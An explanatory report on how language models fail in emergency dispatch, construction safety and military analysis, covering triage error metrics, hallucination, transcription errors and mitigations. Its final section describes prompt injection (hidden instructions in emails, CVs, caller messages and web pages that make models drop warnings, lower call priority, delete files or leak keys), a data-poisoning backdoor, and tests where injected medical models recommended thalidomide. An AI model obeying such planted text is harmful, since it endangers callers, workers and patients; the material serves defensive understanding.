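# Generative AI in emergency dispatch, construction and military decisions: how it fails and how it is tested

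## Where language models are used when errors can kill

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how its input is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and most current ones accept photographs and sound as well as writing. People use them mainly for office work. But emergency call centres and armed forces now also give them tasks in which a wrong, late or missing output can lead to death or serious injury, and researchers are testing them on building-site hazards. Many of these life-critical uses seem routine, such as translating a text message that contains the address an ambulance will drive to.

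American 911 centres handle over 240 million calls a year, according to an industry figure in Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*. US construction recorded 1,075 deaths in 2023, the most since 2011, according to Chaudhary and Uddin's *Large Language Model Integration in Construction Safety*. Falls, slips and trips caused 39.2% of these deaths.

### Language models and classifiers

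A language model splits its input into short pieces of text and computes a probability for every piece that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the text is true, which is partly why models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state as fact something that neither the input nor reality supports. The output can be any text, and two runs on the same input can differ.

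A classifier returns a score or a label from a list its makers fixed in advance, such as "cardiac arrest suspected", rather than free text. An image-recognition system that draws a box around a worker and labels it "no helmet" does the same for pictures. A classifier's mistakes are fairly easy to count because each label is either right or wrong. With a language model's summary of a phone call, testers first have to decide what counts as an error. The summary may include the right address and complaint but leave out the word "unconscious".

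A generative language model can also serve as a classifier if someone instructs it to answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", and it can then be tested exactly like one. Public reports blur the distinction further. A March 2025 fact sheet from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, lists chatbots and live translation under "AI" next to gunshot detectors and wildfire sensors. The phrase "large language model" doesn't always mean a generative model either. Chaudhary and Uddin reviewed 60 journal papers on large language models in construction safety, and 23 of them (38.3%) recommended BERT or one of its relatives, older models that researchers use mostly to sort accident reports into categories. An accuracy figure from one of those 23 papers doesn't show how well a chatbot answers a foreman's question on scaffolding.

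### From a phone call to an ambulance

According to Ramos's *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police dispatch has changed little since the 1980s: a person answers the call, enters the information into a computer, sets the priority and sends an officer. When a model is added to this process, the raw input leads to the model's output, then to a human decision and finally to a physical action.

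In a hypothetical emergency call, a man says that his wife has fallen in the kitchen and is "breathing funny". She has had a cardiac arrest and is gasping, as people often do after one. Speech software transcribes the call, and a language model shortens the transcript to "female, fall at home, breathing", which is accurate but omits that her breathing is abnormal. The dispatcher, who has two other calls waiting, reads the summary and codes the case as a fall, so the ambulance goes to someone else first.

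The chain can break at any link, and between links as well:

- The input may be bad before any software touches it. The caller names the wrong street, the site photograph dates from before someone removed the guardrail, or the informant is lying.
- The model may drop, distort or invent something.
- The output may arrive too late, or in a form that hides the doubt in the original, as "breathing" did above.
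- The person may accept the output without an adequate check, a tendency known as automation bias. He may also reject an output that was correct.
- The crew, the workers or the pilots act on a label and have no access to the words or pictures behind it.

Dispatchers' labels influenced what police officers reported long before language models. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, Cottrell and Hsiung cite the criminologist Hal Pepinsky's finding that patrol officers practically never reported an offence if the dispatcher hadn't named one, even though they were at the scene and could look for themselves. Cottrell and Hsiung add that automated transcription and triage pass a call-taker's error on to further systems, which the rest of the agency has started to rely on.

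The harm from a dispatch error is often a delay in getting help. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) reports a Washington Post analysis of 173 million 911 calls. In 2025, about 14% of patients with suspected cardiac arrest died at the scene when the ambulance came within five minutes, compared with 52% when it took up to ten and nearly 67% when it took up to twenty. The extra minutes may not have caused all the extra deaths, because places with slow ambulances also differ from other places in other ways, and the Post did not tie any individual death to a slow ambulance. Still, nobody doubts that longer waits increase the risk of death, and a misread call can easily add five minutes.

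The same four links exist in construction and military work. On a building site, the input may be a photograph, the output a list of hazards, the decision whether to stop work, and the action a roofer stepping onto a deck. In an intelligence unit, the input may be an intercepted message, the output a summary or a ranked list, the decision a commander's approval, and the action a strike. The fields differ most in how much time people have to catch a mistake and whether anyone can undo it. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance that has already left, which isn't possible with a bomb that has been dropped.

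### What the model is there to do

The same model can be nearly harmless or deadly depending on its role, so it helps to sort uses by role.

In a clerical role, a language model transcribes, translates, summarises or drafts. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a tool that a Pentagon task force built for officials guarding the football World Cup. It cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short message about an incident, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Clerical errors can be dangerous because others act on the paperwork. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe a test of Draft One, which drafts police reports. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera recording the woman had said that there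 were no threats. Officers caught the error because they were trying the tool on a past case. In a live case, the error might have changed how the next patrol approached that person.

In an advisory role, the model makes suggestions and a person decides, with the raw material still available. Dispatchers in Snohomish County, Washington, are piloting such a program, which shows notes and suggested questions on screen during 911 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Software in this role is a decision-support system, a term CISA uses for AI in call centres generally.

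A model in a filtering role determines which calls, pictures or reports a person sees, or sees first. A model in an acting role produces output that causes a physical effect without human approval. Public debate is mostly about the acting role. Ramos says an AI dispatcher that sends officers by itself does not exist yet. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, says a person must explicitly approve every real-world decision, including sending out crews and closing an incident, before an AI system can carry it out.

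That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover most filtering. Snohomish County also has a voice assistant that answers the non-emergency line and transfers a call to a dispatcher if it identifies an emergency. Suppose a woman having a heart attack rings that line because she doesn't want to make a fuss, and mentions a tight feeling in her jaw while complaining about her neighbour's fireworks. If the assistant logs a noise complaint, she gets no ambulance, even though a human has full authority over dispatch, because no dispatcher has heard the call.

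A similar problem can occur on a building site. A contractor's cameras take thousands of pictures a day, and software sends the safety manager only those that seem to show a hazard. Chaudhary and Uddin point out that a simple vision system can detect a "person" and an "edge" without inferring that a person near an edge with no fall protection is in danger. If the software misses an open edge in this way, the manager won't see that picture, however carefully she checks the forty she receives.

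A model might also filter intelligence reports for an analyst. If the analyst's district produces 4,000 reports a day, the model might pass on only the 50 that score highest for a suspected weapons store. One of the other 3,950 could mention that families moved into the building last week. The officer who approves the strike may follow every rule about checking the material in front of him and still never see that report.

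In each case a wrong action would have been visible. When an ambulance is sent to a noise complaint, the crew reports it. Nobody complains about a discarded call or picture, so the error can go on for months unless someone regularly checks a sample of what was discarded. A clerical tool can also become a filter. This happens with call summaries when the dispatcher stops listening to the caller because the summaries are usually fine, and so misses whatever they leave out.

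### Measuring the errors

Suppose an assistant on a non-emergency line takes 10,000 calls, and 100 of them are real emergencies. It should flag those calls and pass them to a person. The base rate, which is the share of critical cases among all cases, is 1% here.

| | Flagged as emergency | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
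| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless calls that it does not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%. The five missed emergencies are under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. The 990 false alarms are over-triage, the opposite error. Most dispatch systems have more than two levels of priority, so under-triage can also mean sending an ambulance at a lower priority than the patient needed.

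Over-triage is the less harmful mistake for any one caller, but it takes staff away from other calls. Fewer than one in eleven of the flagged calls is a real emergency, and staff still have to answer the other 990. They may also come to assume that flags are false alarms. Developers can usually raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity. If a more cautious setting raised sensitivity to 99% and lowered specificity to 70%, the assistant would miss one emergency instead of five and raise 2,970 false alarms instead of 990.

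The table also shows how a true figure can mislead. Of the 8,915 calls that the assistant did not flag, 99.94% were harmless. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, although the assistant missed one emergency in twenty. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The assistant is right in about 90% of cases, while a machine that never flagged anything would be right in 99% and miss every emergency.

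Test results from one call line also don't transfer well to another with a different base rate of emergencies. Non-emergencies can exceed 60% of call volume in some jurisdictions, according to the Police1 article. If the same assistant were moved to a line where 40% of calls are emergencies, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 86% of its flags would be correct, up from 9%. It would also miss 200 emergencies per 10,000 calls instead of five.

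All of this assumes that someone knows which 100 calls were real emergencies. The judgement or outcome used to decide this is called the reference standard. Establishing it for a filter takes a lot of work because someone has to follow up the calls that the system dismissed. KIRO 7 reports that the Snohomish assistant has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, but doesn't report how many emergencies among them the assistant failed to pass on. Without that count, the call volume shows that the system is heavily used but doesn't establish whether it is safe.

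### How widespread the use is

The most recent figure for emergency dispatch comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This includes centres that are only evaluating a product and may not have used it on a live call. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Transcription and translation are clerical tasks, but answering non-emergency calls is filtering, even if it seems routine.

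Other surveys give different figures because they ask different questions. Intrado says that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI. Verizon (2026), which sells network services to public safety agencies, reports that nearly 32% of public safety personnel use AI daily, almost three times the previous year's share. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey in which 42% of centres were not yet using AI but were interested, nearly the opposite of what Carey's 42% means. In the same survey, among centres that had adopted AI, a quarter used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. These figures suggest that filtering was still uncommon. None of these surveys separates language models from classifiers in its headline figure.

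The best figures for defence are for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the same total without "daily", which is probably the safer reading. By September, more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about half a million of them heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The department meant the portal for over 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds opinion piece hostile to the project,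 so roughly two thirds of them now use it in a busy week. These figures count users of an office tool, which Hale describes being used to draft reports to Congress. They don't measure how many strikes or patrols depend on a model's output, which would require figures on systems such as the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining battlefield data and selecting targets.

Construction has no equally good measure of use. The closest is the number of research papers, which in Chaudhary and Uddin's review rose from one in 2020 to 17 in 2024 and 32 in 2025. Academic interest is growing fast, but that is very little evidence of how much building firms use language models. The count also misses informal use, such as foremen photographing a trench and asking a chatbot on their phones whether it looks safe.

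## How models invent, drop and distort information

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge collection of text until it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and make fewer false statements. Hallucination starts in pretraining, and post-training reduces it but does not eliminate it.

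### Why prediction produces falsehoods

A pretrained model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's date of birth never appeared in the text, nothing else there helps to predict it. The most likely continuation of "she was born on" is still a date, so the model supplies one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

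The team, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, compares two tasks: writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder, because a writer of birthdays has to avoid 364 wrong dates while a judge looks at one date at a time. Any model can serve as a judge if a tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The team then proves that

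error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies at that threshold. For birthdays V/E is tiny, and ordinary pretraining makes δ small too. So a model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements, in a test where half of them are true, will write a false birthday at least about 20% of the time.

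In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, even if every sentence in the training text is true. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument.

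Many details in an emergency call, such as a flat number or a surname, are like birthdays in that a model can't work them out from general patterns. The model usually doesn't have to recall them, because the caller provides them. But when the sound is faint or the text is garbled, the model may invent a detail that has the right form.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could make models more likely to say "I don't know" when they lack the answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined,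 only one gave any credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods.

A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy because it gets slightly more questions right, but it answers nearly all of them and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

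The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner requires. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
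|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under every rule except the strictest, a model that is 80% confident gains points on average by answering. Under the strictest, it loses an average of one point. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The team wants each question to include its penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer.

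The rule fits life-critical work only roughly. It penalises every wrong answer equally, although sending an ambulance next door is a much smaller mistake than sending it to the wrong town. It also does not penalise declining to answer, although a dispatcher then has to take over. And it explains invented answers better than omissions, since a summary that leaves out a detail contains no guess to penalise.

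### Four kinds of error

Generative models make four kinds of error in life-critical work, and a check that finds one kind can miss another. The dispatch, building-site and crane examples below are hypothetical.

The best-known kind of error is the invented fact. If a caller puts the phone down for ten seconds, speech software might transcribe the background noise as "he has a knife". The ambulance crew would then wait nearby for the police while the patient bleeds. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording, have made similar errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

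A model's summary can omit a critical fact even when everything in it is true. For example, a night foreman might report in a handover, among thirty other things, that the anchor point by the north stairwell failed its inspection. If the summary covers the deliveries, the weather and the missing drill but not the anchor point, a roofer could clip his line to it the next morning.

Altered details are small and easy to overlook. "1450 Oak Street" becomes "1540 Oak Street", or "he isn't armed any more" becomes "he is armed". A model can also change how certain a statement sounds. People can make this error too. Fox and colleagues found a clinician's note in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

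A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, it may correctly read that a crane can lift 10 tonnes and that the load weighs 8, then conclude that the lift is safe. But the 10-tonne limit applies only at short reach, and the limit at the reach this job needs is 6 tonnes. Someone who only checks that each number matches the manual will miss the error.

Published hallucination rates depend partly on what each study counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), written by a vendor, cites rates of 15–35% for machine-written clinical notes but argues that such studies often count reasonable clinical inferences as fabrications. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) defines an error as any output that contradicts authoritative sources or omits a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary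 for the task. This definition suits life-critical work better, but testers who adopt it need an expert to judge which facts were necessary.

### Error rates in summaries and long documents

Some of the most careful measurements of summaries come from medicine, where testers can compare a note with the conversation behind it. *One note in three* (2026), by the team behind the telephone finding, tested the three scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. Of these, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information on allergies and medication. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied, the rate was 24.8%. The lead author works for a company with its own automated checker, so independent replication would help.

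Omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. *OmitEHR* (2026) had two clinicians review suspected omissions in 25 model-written hospital summaries, and both clinicians confirmed at least one in 24 of the 25. They often disagreed about individual omissions, though. Of 250 suspected omissions, at least one clinician considered 141 meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful.

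Models disagree even more about how much each detail matters. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the same details for importance, agreement was barely above chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, agreement reached 0.66, although that comparison used different models and a larger set of details. An organisation that wants summaries of calls or inspections should therefore write down which details a summary must always keep, such as abnormal breathing or a failed anchor, rather than let the model decide.

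*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test of how models answer questions about long documents. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, generated the documents from a database so that he knew every right answer. He then asked 35 open-weight models trap questions about people and things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. When the documents totalled 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions, the other leading models to about 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%.

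Models generally invented answers more often when inputs were longer. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers more than 10% of the time, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to about 70%. Even models that were good at finding facts could invent answers often. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. These rates of invention are for trap questions, so the share of wrong answers in ordinary use depends on how often people ask about something the documents don't contain. Roig didn't test closed commercial models, which may do better.

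Commercial models can invent software packages, which matters to engineers who let models write their scripts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The best model in a similar study of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%. The worst models have improved since then, but the best have not. Errors can also recur within a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) found that of 299 incorrect references in GPT-5's first answers, 16 (about 5%) came up again in later answers.

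### Speech transcription

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, has one part that encodes the sound and a language model that writes text to match. When a recording contains little or no speech, the language model still writes likely text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper's large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, far more than its open rivals.

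A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues made the problem widely known. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer. The recordings were not emergency calls, but callers who are gasping or hiding also pause.

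Later studies tested Whisper on audio without any speech and reported far higher figures. Barański and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper noises and natural sounds, and large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Zolkepli found that the same version produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other sounds. The figures differ because the studies used different audio and different rules for what counts as output, not because Whisper got worse.

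Zolkepli also shows that failure rates depend heavily on the recordings used. Podcast and YouTube clips already trimmed to the speech produced clear failures 0.41% of the time, compared with 54.7% for uncut YouTube audio. Ordinary errors increase too, with large-v3 getting 3.5% of words wrong on clean read English and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. A dispatch centre therefore can't rely on a published error rate and needs one measured on its own calls, including the hold music, sirens and stretches without speech.

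Training a model to write nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. People in danger repeat themselves, so on an emergency line this could be worse than inventing words during silence. Zolkepli instead trained Whisper on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best version wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips (one of 42) and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

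Other fixes don't change the model. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that Whisper often invents and filtered them out of finished transcripts. The filter misses inventions that aren't on the list.

### What reduces the errors

The most common remedy for invented facts is retrieval. Software searches a set of trusted documents, such as a scaffold manual, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model relies less on its training data and the reader can check the source. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools with questions about a collection of documents. NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers (13%), compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini (40% each). All three had access to the documents, so the test compares ways of using them, and with so few answers the gap could be chance. Retrieval is weakest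 when the documents don't contain the answer, as with Roig's trap questions. It also can't confirm a flat number that was given only in a phone call.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to support an answer often gives incompatible ones from run to run, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Kalai's three birthdays are an example. The method can miss errors that recur. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3 (there is one), so two runs could easily have agreed on a wrong answer.

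In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple consistency check on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system gave no answer. Errors fell for all four models, but so did the number of correct answers. Operators sometimes turn off the randomness in a model's answers instead, by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. This makes the answers more alike without making them more truthful. In Roig's tests, a temperature of zero gave the lowest rate of invention in only 47% of the combinations he tried.

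A second model can check the first one's output against the source. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note below the clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no statement for the checker to look up in the transcript. Asking the best version eight times instead of once raised its score on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634.

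Checkers do worse in real use, where they have no clean copy to compare with. Those giving yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the flawless ones. A checker from the Gemini family did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Checkers are strongest at detecting false statements, but even there the best of the eight versions caught only 51% of the errors in a set of texts labelled by physicians, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

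Detection of omissions improved most when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate. Another caught 36.9%, with a 6.2% false alarm rate, but still missed nearly two thirds. Both methods also fail when a fact dropped from one section appears elsewhere in the note, for instance when the conclusion refers to a finding that is missing from the examination section.

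*OmitEHR*'s dedicated omission detector found omissions that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of 25 summaries, twice as many as a checker built on GPT-5-mini. To do so, it listed ten suspected omissions per summary, of which both clinicians confirmed only about three on average. A hospital might accept that workload, but a dispatcher on a live call has no time for it.

Confidence scores can direct attention to doubtful cases. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but post-training can undo this, as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show. Even good scores don't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. *CARE* (2026) uses labelled examples to set the threshold for flagging, so that the rate of missed errors should stay below a chosen limit. This statistical guarantee depends on the labels.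 On one public set of consultations, the automatic labels picked up just 48% of the hallucinations that clinicians had marked, so the true rate of missed errors could be well above the limit.

Abstention means that the system gives no answer when its confidence is too low. It can prevent many errors, as GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest, but it doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. In the package test, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the requests, which partly explains why it had the smallest share of outputs containing an invented package (2.15%) of the five models. Among the packages it did name, however, its rate of inventions was the highest. People also have to handle the requests that a system refuses. If an assistant on a call line abstained on 31.5% of calls, staff would have to take more than 3,000 of every 10,000, and an emergency among them would wait unless someone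 picked up at once.

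## How text in the input can redirect a model

A caller, a supplier or an enemy can deliberately cause an error by placing an instruction in the material that a model reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Hallucinations and omissions, by contrast, happen without anyone intending them.

Suppose a building firm's software uses a model to summarise emails from suppliers. The developer's instruction might be to summarise the message and list any safety warnings. The software attaches the email to this instruction and passes both to the model as one text. If the email contains an instruction to leave out the warnings, the model predicts its answer from that instruction too, and the most likely continuation may be a summary without warnings.

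*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database can never run data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Developers can label text as data and train the model to give instructions priority, but this only makes the model more likely to respect the label.

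David C, a technical director at the NCSC, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix it in a language model.

An older classifier that sorts accident reports has no written instructions for an attacker to override. Odd wording or a doctored picture can still make it give the wrong label, but a language model that an attacker has redirected can also give a plausible explanation for its wrong answer.

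### Direct, indirect and accidental instructions

In direct injection, the attacker talks or types to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and instead writes something that it reads later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that leads a recruiter's software to approve him for interview. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) formalised the distinction, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In jailbreaking, a related attack, a user tries to get a model past its own safeguards, for example through role-play (*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*).

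Direct and indirect prompt injection are hard to distinguish on a telephone line. A caller who speaks to a voice assistant is its user, and the assistant has to do some of what the caller asks. If a human takes the call and a model only summarises the transcript, the same words reach the model indirectly.

Text written without malice can also redirect a model. A frightened caller might shout to her son in the next room to forget it and hang up, and a model reading the transcript might treat the call as cancelled. A supplier's data sheet might state that it replaces all earlier warnings, meaning those in its own previous editions, and a model might also disregard warnings in the site's other documents. Captured military orders consist largely of instructions, which a model might mistake for its own. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why a defence that looks only for malice can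 miss a dangerous sentence.

### How untrusted text gets in

Emergency centres can't choose who contacts them. In Delaware County, Pennsylvania, software transcribes calls live and uses the details to fill in an incident summary within seconds, according to Police1's *Smarter, faster, safer*. If a language model writes such a summary, its input includes everything the caller says or plays into the phone, along with any text messages and photographs the centre accepts. The obvious harm is that someone could use this input to lower an incident's priority. For example, a man who has beaten his wife could take her phone and send a message worded to make the software rate the incident as resolved.

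KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes a survey with 766 responses from public safety communications staff, in which about 14% of dispatchers said hoaxers had already targeted them with AI tools. These callers use synthetic voices to deceive people and provoke a huge police response, not to inject instructions into a model. Most of them call police departments or courthouses instead of 911, which reveals a caller's location. Voice assistants like Snohomish County's now answer some ordinary ten-digit numbers, according to Police1's sponsored article *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*.

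On a building project, the untrusted text comes from suppliers' data sheets, subcontractors' method statements, emails and notes on drawings. A supplier who wants a product approved has much the same motive as David C's job applicant. The likely harm is that the model omits a warning. For example, its summary of an anchor's data sheet might leave out that the anchor is unsafe in cracked concrete, and an engineer who reads only the summary would approve it for a cracked slab.

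Military analysts collect text written by their enemies. Captured papers, intercepted messages and social media posts may come from someone who expects the other side's software to read them. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) warns investigators who work with open sources that prompt injection will reach their field. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) argues more broadly that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a military strategy. The article, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire, explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which gives armed forces a reason to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public material. A planted instruction could make a model's summary falsely describe a barracks as empty or a clinic as a command post.

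An enemy can also corrupt a model earlier, through its training text, which is called data poisoning. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model print gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. The effect of poisoning stays in the model, whereas an injection acts when the model reads the text, although it can persist if the system saves that text and reads it again.

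No public report seems to document a real prompt injection in emergency dispatch or military use, and the record for construction is unclear. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened, since armed forces would probably keep such an attack secret and a successful one might leave no sign in the output. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's false report, but Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* attributes that report to hallucination.

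There are documented cases in office and coding software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant that contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. In a demonstration, instructions hidden in a web page of technical documentation led another coding assistant to send a secret access key to an outside address. An engineer who lets a model look up documentation while it writes a structural script is exposed to the same type of attack.

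### Tests on medical models

The closest measured evidence on life-critical advice comes from medicine. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, on 12 simulated consultations. They ran each consultation three times per model with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. The injections were meant to make the model recommend a useless or dangerous treatment, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Some injections varied with the patient's complaint, and others cited invented guidelines and studies.

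The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without injection (3.7%). Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues (69.4%). Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In a smaller test of the thalidomide case on larger models, the attack succeeded in five of five runs with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

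The attacker in this study had an unusually strong position. In the test of the larger models, hidden code in the browser altered the patient's message before it reached the model. Such code might also be able to alter the reply on the screen. The results therefore show how readily the models followed planted text, but not how often a patient would face such an attack.

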